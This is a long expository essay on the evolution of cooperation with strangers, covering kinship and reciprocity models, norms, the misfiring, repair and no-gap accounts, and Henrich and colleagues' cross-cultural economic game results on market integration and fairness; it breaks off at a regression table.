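# Markets, Gods and Kinship: How Societies Came to Cooperate with Strangers, and What This Suggests for Societies of People and AI Agents

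## Why cooperation with strangers needs explaining

In the study of behaviour, cooperation means giving up something of one's own to help other people or to avoid harming them. A driver who stops to push someone else's stalled car is cooperating, and so is a passenger who buys a ticket on a train line with no inspectors. People everywhere do such things for their children and friends. In large modern societies, they also do them for strangers they will not meet again. They tip in restaurants far from home, give blood to patients whose names they never learn, and hand in lost wallets. The term for this is impersonal prosociality, which means fairness, trust, honesty and cooperation toward people with whom one has no personal tie.

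Cooperation with strangers is an unusual trait. *The Origins and Psychology of Human Cooperation* (Henrich and Muthukrishna, 2021) reviews experiments in which other primates showed no inclination to cooperate with strangers. Among humans, the scale of cooperation varies widely. In some societies people cooperate mainly within a hamlet or an extended family, while in others thousands or even millions of people routinely cooperate. Most of this growth in scale came within the last 12,000 years.

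Cooperation has plainly helped the species, so *Cooperation*, a draft textbook chapter, objects that discussions too often open by calling cooperation a puzzle. But the benefit to the species does not explain why an individual cooperates. Everyone on a train line gains from the fares that keep it running, including the passenger who never pays, and she also keeps her fare money. This is the free-rider problem. An explanation of cooperation has to show either how cooperating comes to leave the individual better off than not cooperating, or why people cooperate when it doesn't.

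### Where kinship and reciprocity run out

Suppose that a helper gives up c = 1 so that another person gains b = 3. The units might be hours of work, meals or, in biology, expected offspring. Together the two gain 2, but the helper loses 1. Such behaviour can last only if its benefits go disproportionately to other helpers. Henrich and Muthukrishna write the condition as β × b > c, where β measures how much more of the help reaches fellow helpers than reaches people who never help. With these numbers, β must exceed c/b = 1/3.

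Kinship is one way to meet this condition. Relatives share genes, so a gene that inclines people to help their relatives often benefits copies of itself. Here β becomes r, the coefficient of relatedness, which is roughly the chance that two people share a gene through recent common descent. The biologist W. D. Hamilton published the resulting rule, r × b > c, in 1964. For full siblings r is 1/2, and 1/2 × 3 = 1.5, which is more than the cost of 1, so selection favors helping. For first cousins r is 1/8, and 1/8 × 3 = 0.375, which is too low. Selection favors helping a cousin only when the benefit is more than eight times the cost. For two strangers in a city r is close to zero, so no realistic benefit is large enough to satisfy the rule.

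Reciprocity depends on the prospect of meeting again. Suppose that whenever one person helps another, the helper gives up 1 and the other gains 3. Let w be the chance, after each meeting, that the same two people will meet again. If both play "tit for tat", they help the first time and then do whatever the other person did last. Each gains 3 − 1 = 2 per meeting over an expected 1/(1 − w) meetings, for a total of 2/(1 − w). Someone who always cheats gains 3 from a tit-for-tat partner at the first meeting and nothing afterwards. Helping therefore beats cheating when 2/(1 − w) > 3, or w > 1/3. The general rule is w > c/b, where c is what the helper gives up and b is what the other person gains. Neighbours with a 90 percent chance of meeting again can expect ten meetings and a gain of 20 each, while a cheat would gain 3. A tourist at a market stall she will never revisit has w = 0, so she would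 gain 2 by helping and 3 by cheating.

A stranger met only once is not kin and will have no later chance to return help. Reciprocity also works less well in larger groups, because a member who responds to a shirker by withholding effort also hurts everyone who contributed. Kinship and reciprocity also don't explain why neighbouring peoples in the same surroundings cooperate over different things. Some cooperate only in warfare and fishing, while others just downstream cooperate only in building houses and holding rituals. Close ties can even undermine wider cooperation. Henrich and Muthukrishna describe nepotism and cronyism as small-scale cooperation, among relatives and friends, at the expense of cooperation on a larger scale.

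Reputation extends reciprocity because people can help those who have helped others. In the simplest model, this sustains cooperation only if the chance of knowing a partner's record exceeds c/b, again 1/3. But *Indirect Reciprocity under Incomplete Observation* (Nakamura and Masuda, 2011) notes that people in a relatively large society may not know one another's reputation even at second hand. The gossip they must then rely on can be biased or dishonest, as *Four Puzzles of Reputation-Based Cooperation* explains. People also belong to several groups at once, and *Indirect reciprocity undermines indirect reciprocity destabilizing large-scale cooperation* (Schnell and Muthukrishna, 2024) uses a model to show that concern for one's reputation in a smaller group can undermine reputation in the larger one.

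### Norms, institutions and competition between groups

That leaves culture, the part of behaviour that people learn from one another. A norm is a rule of conduct that people in a group expect one another to follow, sustained by approval, sanction or habit. Queueing at a bus stop is a norm. No written rule requires it, but others object when someone pushes in. An institution is a lasting set of norms, roles and beliefs that organizes a kind of interaction. A weekly street market, for example, has norms about honest weights, roles for sellers and buyers, and a general belief that the coins will still be accepted next week.

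Norms affect what people will give up for others. Henrich and Muthukrishna report an experiment that House and colleagues ran with 833 children and 255 adults in eight populations, from Tanzanian hunter-gatherers to residents of Berlin. Participants could either take two rewards and leave an anonymous partner with none, or take one and give the partner one. Before choosing, they watched a video in which an adult from their community approved of the equal choice, the selfish choice, or both. In every population, children shifted toward whatever the adult had approved, and during middle childhood their choices came to follow the norms of the adults around them. Since the researchers assigned the videos at random, the shift is good evidence that norms influence whether people make sacrifices for others, at least small ones.

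Norms need some kind of enforcement, but if punishing a free rider is a burden, people will prefer to leave it to others, so enforcement becomes a cooperation problem too. Some societies have found ways around this. In a Fijian village where Henrich did fieldwork, people who repeatedly break the rules lose the protection of a good reputation. One family broke the rules by working on Sundays. While they were away, someone stole their cooking pots and crops, and someone set fire to one of their fields at night. The village would have hunted for the culprit if the family had been in good standing, but the neighbours let it pass. This sort of punishment places little burden on the punisher, who may even gain by keeping what he steals.

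The same sanction enforces help with village projects, the ban on Sunday work and a rule about which way a house should face. In the mathematical models, too, punishment and reputation can sustain almost any behaviour that disadvantages the individual, whether or not it is useful. So enforcement alone cannot explain why so many large societies have ended up with norms that favour cooperation.

One proposed answer is cultural group selection, in which norms and institutions spread because groups that have them outgrow or conquer other groups, attract their members, or serve as models for them to copy. Learning and punishment first lead different groups to settle on different norms. Groups whose norms bring prosperity, larger populations or security then gain an advantage over the rest, and their norms spread with them. This can happen through war, but also peacefully. Other countries borrowed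 from the US Constitution as the United States grew prominent. The large polygynous families of nineteenth-century Mormons helped their religion expand quickly. Migrants move toward prosperous places, and their children usually take up the local customs. The groups don't need to meet, since a drought may ruin a group that has no custom of sharing food and spare another that has one.

Some evolutionary psychologists, including Steven Pinker, distrust explanations that appeal to selection among groups. The standard objection, which comes from genetics, is that free riders do well inside a cooperative group and migration soon blurs the differences between groups. Henrich and Muthukrishna reply that punishment and reputation deal with free riders inside the group, so competition between groups only has to select among norms that are already stable. They also argue that culture keeps groups more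 distinct than genes do. Among four Kenyan ethnic groups, up to 22 percent of the variation in norms lay between groups, whereas the comparable genetic figure for African tribal populations is around 0.2 percent. If F is the share of variation between groups, competition between groups can favour cooperation when F/(1 − F) × b > c, where b is the benefit and c is the cost. At 22 percent, the benefit must be about three and a half times the cost, slightly more than the 3 to 1 of the example above. At 0.2 percent, it must be about 500 times the cost. This difference is a strong reason to treat the cultural case separately from the genetic one, but it doesn't show whether competition between groups actually spread any particular norm.

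### Four games for measuring how people treat strangers

Stories about wallets are too inexact for comparing societies, so many researchers use economic games. Players receive real money, do not learn who their partners are, and usually play once. Ensminger and Henrich (2014), in *Introduction, Project History, and Guide to the Volume*, argue that real stakes discourage the empty talk that hypothetical questions encourage. Researchers usually compare players' choices with those of an imaginary player who cares only about maximizing his own money.

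In the dictator game, the simplest of the games, two players receive a sum, the first decides how to divide it, and the game ends. A player who only wants to maximize their own money gives nothing. Because the second player cannot retaliate, Ensminger and Henrich regard the amount given as the closest available to a pure measure of fairness.

In the ultimatum game, the second player can accept or reject the first player's offer. If she accepts, both take their shares, and if she rejects, both get zero. A money-maximizing second player would accept any positive amount, and a money-maximizing first player, knowing this, would offer the smallest amount possible. Rejections measure how much money people will give up to punish offers they find unfair. Offers are harder to interpret, because a selfish player who fears rejection may offer as much as a fair one. In some versions, the second player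 states in advance which offers she would reject, so researchers also learn how she would respond to offers the first player did not make.

In the third-party punishment game, two people play a dictator game while a third, who has half as much money as the pair, decides whether to pay to punish the first player. *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (Henrich et al., 2010) gives an example with a $100 stake. The first player gives the second $10 and keeps $90. The third player, who has $50, spends $10 to punish the first, who loses triple that amount, $30. The first player ends with $60, the second with $10, and the third with $40.

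| | First player | Second player | Third player |
|---|---|---|---|
| No punishment | $90 | $10 | $50 |
| Punishment | $60 | $10 | $40 |

Punishing leaves the third player $10 poorer and gains him nothing, so a third player who cared only about money would never do it. A first player who cared only about money would then have nothing to fear and would give zero. The third player's spending measures third-party punishment, which means accepting a loss to punish someone who wronged another person. The first player's offer again reflects both fairness and fear of the penalty.

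The public goods game measures cooperation in a group. Each player receives some money and may put any part of it into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by a number greater than one but smaller than the number of players, then divides it equally among all players, regardless of who contributed. If four players have $10 each and the pot is doubled, each ends with $20 when all give everything. If one player keeps his $10 while the others give theirs, the pot of $30 becomes $60, the three contributors end with $15 each, and he has $25. Players get back only 50 cents of each dollar they contribute, so someone who wants only to maximize their own money contributes nothing. Experiments on reputation and punishment have mostly used fairly small groups, and *Cooperation in Groups of Different Sizes* notes that there is little evidence on larger ones.

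Real people rarely play like the money-maximizer. In the fifteen societies that Henrich and colleagues studied, average dictator offers ran from 26 to 47 percent of the stake. Henrich and colleagues think that anonymity removes cues of kinship, friendship and rank, so players fall back on local norms for dealing with outsiders. Other researchers attribute the offers to instincts from small-group life. Players may also give because they doubt that their choices are secret. Ensminger and Henrich report a test of this, using a version of the dictator game in which even the experimenter could not learn who gave what. The added secrecy made little difference among the Orma and the Samburu, two Kenyan herding peoples, and rather more among adults in rural Missouri.

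### Three accounts, and the trouble with correlations

There are three accounts of which institutions made people fairer to strangers. According to the market account, people who live by buying and selling adopt norms of fair dealing because these norms make exchange with strangers worthwhile. The religious account holds that belief in gods who watch how people treat one another, and punish or reward them for it, discouraged cheating when no human was looking. According to the kinship account, as clans, cousin marriage and extended households weakened, people needed to deal with outsiders more and so came to trust them more.

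Each account predicts a pattern across societies, but finding that pattern does not prove the account right. For example, people in richer countries tend to trust strangers more, but *Mapping the end of incest and dawn of individualism* (2019), a Harvard news release about research on kinship, says that nobody yet knows which causes which. Trust may raise incomes by making trade easier. Wealth may make trust less risky, since a person with savings can afford to lose a little to a cheat. Or honest courts may increase both, so that trust and wealth rise together even if neither affects the other.

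Shared history can also create false patterns. Neighbouring societies often have common ancestors or had the same missionaries, so ten villages with the same inheritance may be closer to one independent observation than to ten. In the data of Henrich and colleagues, for example, the link between following a world religion and making higher offers disappeared once they adjusted for continent.

The best remedy is an experiment that assigns the supposed cause at random, as House and colleagues did with their videos, but no one can assign marriage systems to large populations for centuries. The next best is a natural experiment, in which a historical accident changes the supposed cause in some places but not others, for reasons unrelated to the outcome. Schulz, Bahrami-Rad and colleagues (2019), in *The Church, intensive kinship, and global psychological variation*, concede that without a decisive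 natural experiment it is difficult to establish causal links beyond challenge. They instead test the same prediction by comparing countries, regions of Europe, and children of immigrants who grew up in the same country. Comparing regions within one country, for example, holds national laws constant, though the regions may still differ in wealth.

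## Three accounts of how evolved social instincts work among strangers

Some researchers think kindness to strangers can be explained without institutions such as markets, religion and looser kinship. A traveller might eat lunch alone in a town she will never revisit and leave the waiter a cash tip that nobody she knows will ever hear about. Neither kinship nor reciprocity gives her a reason to tip.

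Two terms help sort the explanations. A mismatch is a difference between the setting where a social instinct or rule of thumb worked well and the setting where people now use it. A repair is a norm or institution that restores cooperation where older instincts and rules of thumb no longer secure it.

On the misfiring view, the traveller tips because the waiter triggers instincts that evolved for kin and regular partners. Her kindness comes from the mismatch between the setting those instincts evolved in and the one she is in. On the repair view, that mismatch would keep her from tipping if she had only her instincts, and she tips because she grew up with norms that cover strangers. On the no-gap view, the mismatch was never very large, because people were cooperating with many non-relatives long before there were towns.

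### Misfiring

Burnham and Johnson (2005), in *The Biological and Evolutionary Logic of Human Cooperation*, argue that cooperation with anonymous strangers is maladaptive, meaning that it lowers the cooperator's own chances of surviving and reproducing. They also argue that it evolved through selection among individuals, with no need for selection among groups. The usual argument for misfiring goes as follows:

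1. Our ancestors lived in small groups, where they met the same people again and again and news of bad behaviour spread.
2. In such groups, cooperating and punishing cheats paid off, because others shunned or punished those who didn't cooperate.
3. Anonymous, one-time meetings were rare, so natural selection did little to fit human behaviour to them.
4. Modern life is full of such meetings, and people carry the old habits into them.

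Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011), in *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity in one-shot encounters*, offer a more careful version that doesn't require anyone to be confused. In their account, people can never be sure that they are meeting someone for the last time, so they can make two kinds of mistake. They can help someone they never see again and lose the value of that help once, or they can cheat someone they would have gone on meeting and lose the whole relationship.

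The second mistake is usually much worse. Suppose again that when one person helps, the helper loses 1 point and the other person gains 3. The meeting looks like a one-time encounter, but there is a 16 percent chance that the two people will meet ten times. The partner begins by helping and stops if cheated. If they meet ten times, helping each time gains 10 × 2 = 20 points and cheating gains 3, so helping is better by 17. If they meet only once, helping is worse by 1. On average, helping is better by 0.16 × 17 − 0.84 × 1 = 1.88 points.

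Delton and colleagues simulated this with populations of 500 agents over 10,000 generations. Agents met in pairs, received an imperfect clue about whether they would meet again, and formed the most accurate belief the clue allowed. Those that earned more left more offspring. The first generation almost never cooperated when it believed a meeting was one-time. When half of all meetings were one-time and such beliefs were wrong 16 percent of the time, later generations cooperated in 96 percent of the meetings they believed to be one-time if lasting relationships averaged ten rounds, and in 87 percent if they averaged five. With better clues, these beliefs were wrong only 7 percent of the time, and agents still cooperated in 47 percent of such meetings when lasting relationships averaged ten rounds.

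This only partly explains the tip. With the numbers above, helping is worthwhile only if the chance of a lasting relationship is above 1 in 18, or about 6 percent. If the traveller has one chance in a thousand of becoming a regular at the restaurant, she loses by tipping. The argument explains her tip only if her feelings are suited to a world in which people who met once were more likely to meet again. Delton and colleagues think that human feelings were shaped in such a world, because people travelled on foot and populations were small.

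The misfiring view does not easily explain differences between societies. Instincts that all humans share should produce roughly the same treatment of strangers everywhere. A defender could add that people adjust to how often they meet the same people, but then villagers should be more generous in anonymous games than people who deal with strangers every day. In the fifteen societies that Henrich and colleagues compared, offers were instead higher where people bought a larger share of their food. Delton and colleagues don't claim that reciprocity is the only force behind human cooperation, so they could attribute such differences to culture, but they would then be accepting a good part of the repair view.

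### Can people tell a stranger from a neighbour?

Fehr and Henrich (2003), in *Is Strong Reciprocity a Maladaptation?*, raise two objections to the third step of the misfiring argument. They first argue that people adjust readily to one-time meetings. In public goods games that allowed players to punish one another, players contributed 95 percent of their money when they stayed with the same group, but only 60 to 70 percent when they met each group once. In a series of ultimatum games, 82 percent of the players who received offers immediately held out for more once future partners could see their record. Nor did players secretly doubt the instructions. Of the 120 participants Fehr and Henrich asked in anonymous one-time games, 96 percent said they had believed them.

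These results are strong evidence against the idea that people treat all meetings alike. They are much weaker evidence against the account that Delton and colleagues published eight years later. Their simulated agents also cooperated more when they expected to meet again, and kept cooperating at a lower rate when they didn't. A drop from 95 percent to 60 or 70 percent resembles that pattern, though the simulations used a different game.

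Fehr and Henrich also argue that our ancestors met strangers often, and that much depended on how they handled these meetings. Severe droughts struck the Kalahari about twice a century and forced people to travel far for water. In the drought of 1952, seven groups of San foragers gathered at a water hole that many of them had not used in living memory. Among the !Kung, a San people, an adult with grown children had about 24 partners in *hxaro*, a system of long-term gift exchange, and families sometimes walked 200 kilometres to stay with one. There they shared water and meat with the partner's whole camp, though they had no lasting tie with most of its members. In Australia, many groups had rituals for bringing strangers peacefully into camp, and usually killed strangers who did not perform them.

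Generosity evolved in the simulations above even though half of all meetings were one-time, so the presence of strangers alone does not refute the argument. The danger they posed is a bigger problem. If a person stands to lose more than about 3.2, instead of 1, by trusting the wrong stranger, a 16 percent chance of a lasting relationship no longer makes the gamble worth taking, and a person could lose everything to a stranger who had come to raid the camp. We would therefore expect people to have evolved to be wary of strangers, at least when much was at stake. This reasoning does not extend to small stakes, such as leaving a few coins on a restaurant table.

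The temptation to cheat varied too. Let g be what each person gains per meeting when both cooperate rather than both cheat, and let t be the extra gain from cheating someone who cooperates. Fehr and Henrich show that cooperation is the better choice only if the chance of meeting again is above t/(g + t). With g = 2 and t = 1, as in the example, the threshold is 1/3. If a drought raises the value of keeping all the water so that t = 18, the threshold rises to 0.9. Someone who lived through both situations could have done best by cooperating in one and cheating in the other, even with the same partner. Fehr and Henrich conclude that people who could make such distinctions should also be able to adjust their behavior when the chance is zero. That is persuasive about people who know the chance is zero, but Delton and colleagues deny that anyone in the ancestral world could have known it.

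Fehr and Henrich also object to the misfiring view on the grounds that many monkeys and apes live in small groups with plenty of repeated contact, yet don't repay gifts or punish cheats among unrelated strangers. Zoo animals often live in much larger groups than wild ones, and they don't become mistakenly generous either. So life in small groups is not enough to produce human kindness. The misfiring view needs something more, which could be culture but could also be a better memory for who did what.

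### Repair

The repair view accepts that human instincts took shape in smaller societies and denies that they stretch to strangers unaided. Its argument also has four steps:

1. People have evolved instincts for cooperating with relatives, regular partners and perhaps members of their own tribe.
2. These instincts do not by themselves secure fair dealing among strangers in a large society.
3. Learned norms, backed by punishment and reputation, can secure it.
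4. Competition between groups spread the norms that made dealings with strangers go well, and in time people came to care about following them.

Henrich and colleagues describe such norms as "domesticating our innate psychology". Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2003), in *Cultural Evolution of Human Cooperation*, start from a larger group than the family. In their "tribal social instincts" hypothesis, competition among tribes of at least a few hundred people first spread cooperative customs, and genes then adapted to life under those customs, producing instincts for loyalty to a tribe. Larger societies had to find "work-arounds", their term for arrangements that use these tribal instincts to get cooperation on a larger scale. An army, for example, divides thousands of recruits into squads that eat, sleep and train together, so that each soldier fights partly for people he knows.

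The structure of modern institutions seems to be weaker support for Richerson and colleagues' hypothesis than the strong support they consider it. Small units also make it easier to give orders and notice who is missing, so an army might have squads even if its soldiers had no tribal instincts.

The repair view better explains differences between societies, because it predicts that people will treat strangers according to local norms. A traveller from a country without tipping, for example, would be expected to leave no tip unless she had learned the local custom. The video experiment by House and colleagues fits this prediction. Henrich and Muthukrishna report that adults more often chose to share equally where people judged that choice correct, and that children's choices developed differently across societies as they grew up. An instinct that simply matured with age would not produce such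 differences in development.

But the second step of the argument is hard to test. Every known society has norms, so no one can observe how people would treat strangers without them. An experiment can show that a norm raises or lowers sharing, as this one did, without showing how much people would share from instinct alone. In the fifteen societies that Henrich and colleagues studied, even the lowest average offer in the dictator game was about a quarter of the money. Shared instincts might explain that common minimum, and norms the differences above it.

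### No great gap

Both views so far assume that ancestral people rarely had to cooperate beyond a small circle. A growing body of work on foragers challenges this. Hill, Walker and colleagues (2011), in *Co-residence patterns in hunter-gatherer societies show unique human social structure*, found that most people in a residential group were genetically unrelated to one another across 32 foraging societies, as summarized by Glowacki and Lew-Levy (2021) in *How small-scale societies achieve large-scale cooperation*. Marriage and friendship tied many of them together, and they often moved between camps. A camp might hold only 10 to 30 people, but over his lifetime a man among the Hadza, who forage in Tanzania, can expect to talk with more than 400 other men and hunt with more than 300.

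Foragers also hunted and fought together in large numbers. Boyd and Richerson, in *Large-scale cooperation in small-scale foraging societies*, gather evidence from archaeology, travellers' reports and early ethnography. In 1771 a European traveller in northern Canada saw between 350 and 600 people hunting caribou with a driveline, a long row of stone piles or fences that steers a herd toward waiting hunters. Some 8,500 years ago, hunters in Colorado drove about 200 bison into a ravine, and archaeologists estimate from the amount of meat that about 150 people took part. In one raid in nineteenth-century Alaska, 350 to 400 men attacked a village of about 600.

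Boyd and Richerson conclude that the misfiring view, which they call the "mismatch hypothesis", is wrong. If people cooperated in groups of hundreds for much of the last few hundred thousand years, natural selection had plenty of time to remove any tendency that harmed those who had it. So the psychology behind large-scale cooperation is probably an adaptation to living in groups that cooperated on that scale.

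Boyd and Richerson looked for evidence where they expected to find it, so their cases show what mobile foragers could do but not how often they did it. There is little evidence from Africa, where modern humans evolved. No one has observed large communal hunts or wars among the Hadza or the Ju/'hoansi, the best-known foragers of Africa's open country. Boyd and Richerson reply that herders long ago took over the moist grasslands, where big migrating herds would have made such hunts worthwhile. They add that two of three informative Middle Stone Age sites in East Africa suggest communal hunting, though three sites is a small sample.

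Even if the hunts were common, the hunters were not strangers in the traveller's sense. They usually spoke the same language and belonged to a population of perhaps a few thousand, and a man who hung back would have to face the others afterwards. Glowacki and Lew-Levy stress how far cooperation reached, but they grant that most of it was local and involved relatives or people who returned favours.

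Peaceful dealings with real outsiders seem to have depended on rules. In northern California, a trader could approach another tribe's village, announce himself and ask for his trading partner. Anyone who robbed him would create a grievance that someone eventually had to settle with goods, perhaps after a damaging war. Such rules are a repair, made by people who lived entirely by hunting and gathering. Boyd and Richerson themselves argue that learned norms explain much of the cooperation among foragers. Their evidence counts against the misfiring account, but its main implication for the repair account is that the repair happened earlier.

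### Sharing in a camp and splitting money with a stranger

Deb (2023), in *Markets, Religion, Community Size and the Evolution of Fairness?*, uses the no-gap argument against Henrich and colleagues. According to Deb, their theory assumes that ancestral people dealt mostly with kin, lived in groups of relatives, and had no formal norms of cooperation. Deb replies that present-day foragers live in shifting camps with low relatedness, hunt together, share food widely, help raise one another's children, and have formal norms for redistributing essential goods. Deb concludes that fairness cannot be a recent product of markets.

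Deb is right about the camps. Research on who lives with whom makes Henrich and colleagues' phrase "kin-based foraging bands" misleading. But their argument doesn't depend on it. They contrast strangers with "kin and long-term relationships", and an unrelated neighbour in a camp counts as a long-term relationship. Their argument also allows for foragers having norms, since they treat norms as a general product of human learning. They claim that fairness in brief exchanges between strangers required particular norms.

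The disagreement is about what fairness means. In the journal version of the article (2025), Deb takes it to mean "equity in distributions". Suppose a hunter brings home 20 kilograms of meat. His neighbour has five children and has killed nothing all week, so the neighbour's family gets 12 kilograms and the hunter's gets 8. This split is fair if meat is shared according to need. The hunter knows the family, they can ask him for more, other people can see what he gives, and next month he may be the one without meat.

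An experimenter hands the same hunter a day's wages and asks how much he wants to give to an anonymous person. A rule of giving according to need doesn't help him much, because he knows his own children are hungry but not whether the other person is. He could keep most of the money without breaking any norm he holds. Someone from a city might give half because "split it evenly" is her usual rule for people she knows nothing about, even if she has never shared a meal with her neighbors.

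Sharing food in a camp and dividing money in an anonymous game are different practices, and neither is a good measure of the other. A low offer in an anonymous game doesn't show that foragers lack fairness, so Deb is right to object to any history of fairness in general that rests on such games. Generous sharing in a camp doesn't contradict a theory about strangers, because it doesn't show how people would treat someone they cannot identify. A better test would ask the same people to divide both food and money, sometimes with a campmate whose needs they know and sometimes with an unknown person. The no-gap view would be much stronger if people with strong sharing norms also gave generously to unknown partners whose need was plain.

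The no-gap view predicts that fairness will vary between societies with local sharing rules and the demands of making a living, and will not generally rise as markets grow. Some evidence supports the part about making a living. Communal hunts, for example, are more common above 30 degrees of latitude, where people could intercept migrating herds and needed fat and hides for the winter.

### Three ways a repair can work

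A repair can change people's incentives, what they value, or whom they meet. In the running example, someone in a one-time meeting with a helpful partner ends with 2 if she helps and 3 if she cheats. A fine of more than 1 for cheating would make helping the better choice, as would a sense of shame that bothers her more than losing 1. An arrangement that raises the chance of meeting again above 1/3 would also work, because ordinary reciprocity could then sustain helping.

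Northern Californians changed incentives by demanding compensation when someone robbed a trader. *Hxaro* changed whom people met: a !Kung family in a drought could go to a camp where they already had a partner, instead of begging from people they had no tie to. Changes in values are harder to observe, but Henrich and colleagues rely on them when they write that people gradually internalize norms, or come to want what the norms require.

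These repairs fail in different circumstances. Incentives stop working when nobody is watching or able to punish. In experiments that Fehr and Henrich describe, contributions to a public good collapsed once players could no longer earn a reputation by contributing. Arranging for people to meet partners they know doesn't help a visitor who has none. Values can still work in private, but they often depend on what other people do. In one experiment, about half of the players contributed to a common pot if others did, mostly giving somewhat less than the average, while roughly 30 percent gave nothing regardless of what others gave. In such a group, the conditional givers are disappointed by each round's total and give less in the next. Lasting cooperation may therefore require some enforcement, or a way to keep free riders out, in addition to good values.

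Any of these repairs could apply in a restaurant. A service charge would change the incentive, or the traveller could eat at an inn owned by a friend's cousin, who would mention her visit. But she has paid in cash, among people she will never see again, and no one made her leave a tip. The remaining explanation is her values, and the misfiring and repair accounts differ on where she got them. If travellers from countries with and without tipping left similar amounts in the same restaurant, even on a first visit, that would favour a shared instinct, while if each left what was customary at home, that would favour learned norms. However, an empty restaurant removes the incentive only for someone who thinks she is alone. A traveller who believes that a god is watching her may still expect to answer for what she leaves.

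## Market integration, fairness and punishment in fifteen societies

If people learn from those around them how to treat strangers, generosity to strangers should vary from place to place. For a long time, researchers could not tell from economic games whether it does, because nearly all the players were university students, and students in Pittsburgh, Ljubljana, Jerusalem and Tokyo played the ultimatum game similarly.

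In 1995 Joseph Henrich, then a graduate student, ran the game with the Machiguenga, who clear and farm small plots in the Peruvian Amazon. According to Ensminger and Henrich, he expected them to play like everyone else. Instead they offered 26 percent of the money on average and rejected only one of 21 offers. Henrich worried that his instructions were at fault, so he ran the game again with graduate students in Los Angeles, for a matching stake of $160. All but one split the money evenly.

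### The first round

Twelve fieldworkers ran the ultimatum game in fifteen small-scale societies in twelve countries, with stakes of a day's wage or more. *In Search of Homo Economicus* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2001) gave the first results, and *"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2005) gave a fuller account covering 564 pairs of players. Average offers in industrial societies usually fall between 40 and 50 percent. In these societies they ranged from 25 percent among the Quichua of Ecuador to 57 percent among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. Responses also varied widely. The Tsimane of Bolivia accepted all 70 offers, though nearly half were for 30 percent or less, while the Hadza of Tanzania rejected about a quarter of theirs.

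Many players seemed to treat the games as something they already knew. The Orma of Kenya called the public goods game *harambee*, after their village collections for schools and roads, and contributed 58 percent of their money. Hadza hunters share meat widely, but many do so reluctantly, for fear of gossip and ostracism. In the ultimatum game, they made low offers, which were often refused. Aché hunters in Paraguay leave a kill at the edge of camp for others to find and divide, and 94 percent of the Aché players offered more than 40 percent. The Aché result is weaker evidence because the fieldworker explained the game by comparing it to dividing the fat of a hunted animal.

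The team also ranked the societies by how much people gained from working with others outside the immediate family, and by how much they relied on markets. The Machiguenga came near the bottom on the first scale because each family produces almost everything alone. The Lamalera came at the top because a whaling boat needs a crew of a dozen or more. Together the two rankings accounted for 68 percent of the variation in average offers. A player's age, sex and relative wealth didn't consistently predict their offer.

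The ranking of market integration was the weak point, because it rested on the fieldworkers' judgement and correlated closely with their rankings of how anonymous daily dealings were (0.93) and how complex the society was (0.91). With only fifteen societies, researchers could hardly separate the three. Procedures also differed between sites. Players in Lamalera divided cigarettes so that the game would not look like gambling, and some researchers gathered the players in one place while others went from house to house. Ensminger and Henrich now call the lack of a strict protocol a mistake, though probably a necessary one when nobody knew whether such experiments could work in remote villages.

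### How the second round worked

For the second round, published in 2010, Henrich and colleagues recruited 2,148 people from fifteen populations, ten of them new to the project. The participants ranged from nomadic Hadza foragers to employees of small firms in Accra, Ghana, and residents of a town in rural Missouri. In most places the same people played the dictator game and then the ultimatum game, and mostly different people played the third-party punishment game. The stake was a day's local wage, about $2 in many of the poorer places and $50 in Missouri.

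This time everyone used the same script. According to Henrich and colleagues' supporting material, players heard the script in their own language and then had to state correctly, for two test cases in a row, how much each person would take home. Those who found the arithmetic hard could move coins between piles and count them. Local assistants turned their backs while players decided. The team took particular care to prevent collusion. In other experiments some members had run, young activists had told a whole village to split the money evenly, and nearly everyone complied.

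The researchers also replaced the market ranking with a measurement. They asked households to recall everything they had eaten in the past 24 hours and where it came from, converted the amounts to calories, and calculated the share that the household had bought. If a family eats 10,000 calories in a day and 2,500 of them come from rice, sugar and cooking oil bought at a shop, its market integration is 25 percent. The analysis used the average for each community, partly because a single household's purchases change from week to week and partly because norms belong to groups.

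Food often takes up 60 to 80 percent of household spending in poorer countries, so the share of calories people buy is a sensible measure of market integration, but it leaves out what they sell. The Au of Papua New Guinea buy 1 percent of their calories, yet they grow cash crops on about half their land. Henrich and colleagues also recorded how often people bought goods to resell, but dropped this measure because few people in the sample did this kind of trading. It had almost no relation to the share of calories bought (a correlation of −0.10). A family that buys all its rice from a shopkeeper it has known for years scores high on purchased calories, while a family that sells coffee to passing dealers but eats from its garden scores low. If fairness comes from dealing with strangers, purchased calories are therefore only a rough guide to how much a community does this.

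### Offers rise with the share of food people buy

The table lists the populations by how much of their food they buy, from least to most.

| Population | Calories bought (%) | Average dictator offer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Hadza, Tanzania | 0 | 26 |
| Au, Papua New Guinea | 1 | 41 |
| Tsimane, Bolivia | 7 | 26 |
| Yasawa, Fiji | 21 | 35 |
| Shuar, Ecuador | 22 | 35 |
| Sursurunga, Papua New Guinea | 24 | 41 |
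| Gusii, Kenya | 28 | 33 |
| Maragoli, Kenya | 43 | 35 |
| Dolgan and Nganasan, Siberia | 63 | 37 |
| Samburu, Kenya | 69 | 40 |
| Isanga village, Tanzania | 70 | 36 |
| Orma, Kenya | 72 | 42 |
| Sanquianga, Colombia | 82 | 47 |
| Accra, Ghana | 100 | 42 |
| Rural Missouri, United States | 100 | 47 |

The correlation between the two columns is r = 0.72, so 52 percent (0.72²) of the variation in average offers goes along with market integration. With only fifteen averages, the estimate is imprecise, and the 95 percent interval for the correlation runs from 0.4 to 1.0.

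Much of the pattern depends on the Hadza and the Tsimane, who buy very little food and made the lowest offers. The link is weaker among the other thirteen populations, where the averages in the table give a correlation of about 0.58, so market integration goes along with roughly a third of the variation. The Tsimane games also had procedural problems. In one case players heard the instructions late in the day and came back to play the next morning, and another session followed a Sunday church service. When Henrich and colleagues left the Tsimane out of their analysis of individual offers, the link with market integration held up in the dictator game but was no longer statistically significant in the ultimatum game (p = 0.13).

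Populations that buy more food may also be richer or live in bigger villages, so the team used regression, which estimates how offers change with one variable while the others stay the same. The two main variables were market integration and whether a player followed a world religion, which here meant Christianity or Islam. The controls were age, sex, education, income, wealth, household size and community size. None of these seven had a statistically significant link with offers across the three games together, so richer or better-educated people don't seem to have simply given more.

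| | Dictator game | Ultimatum game | Third-party punishment game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in offer for each extra percentage point of calories bought | 0.17 | 0.098 | 0.11 |
| Change in offer for following a world religion | 6.4 | 10.4 | 0.45 |
| Predicted change from both together | 23 | 20 | 11 |

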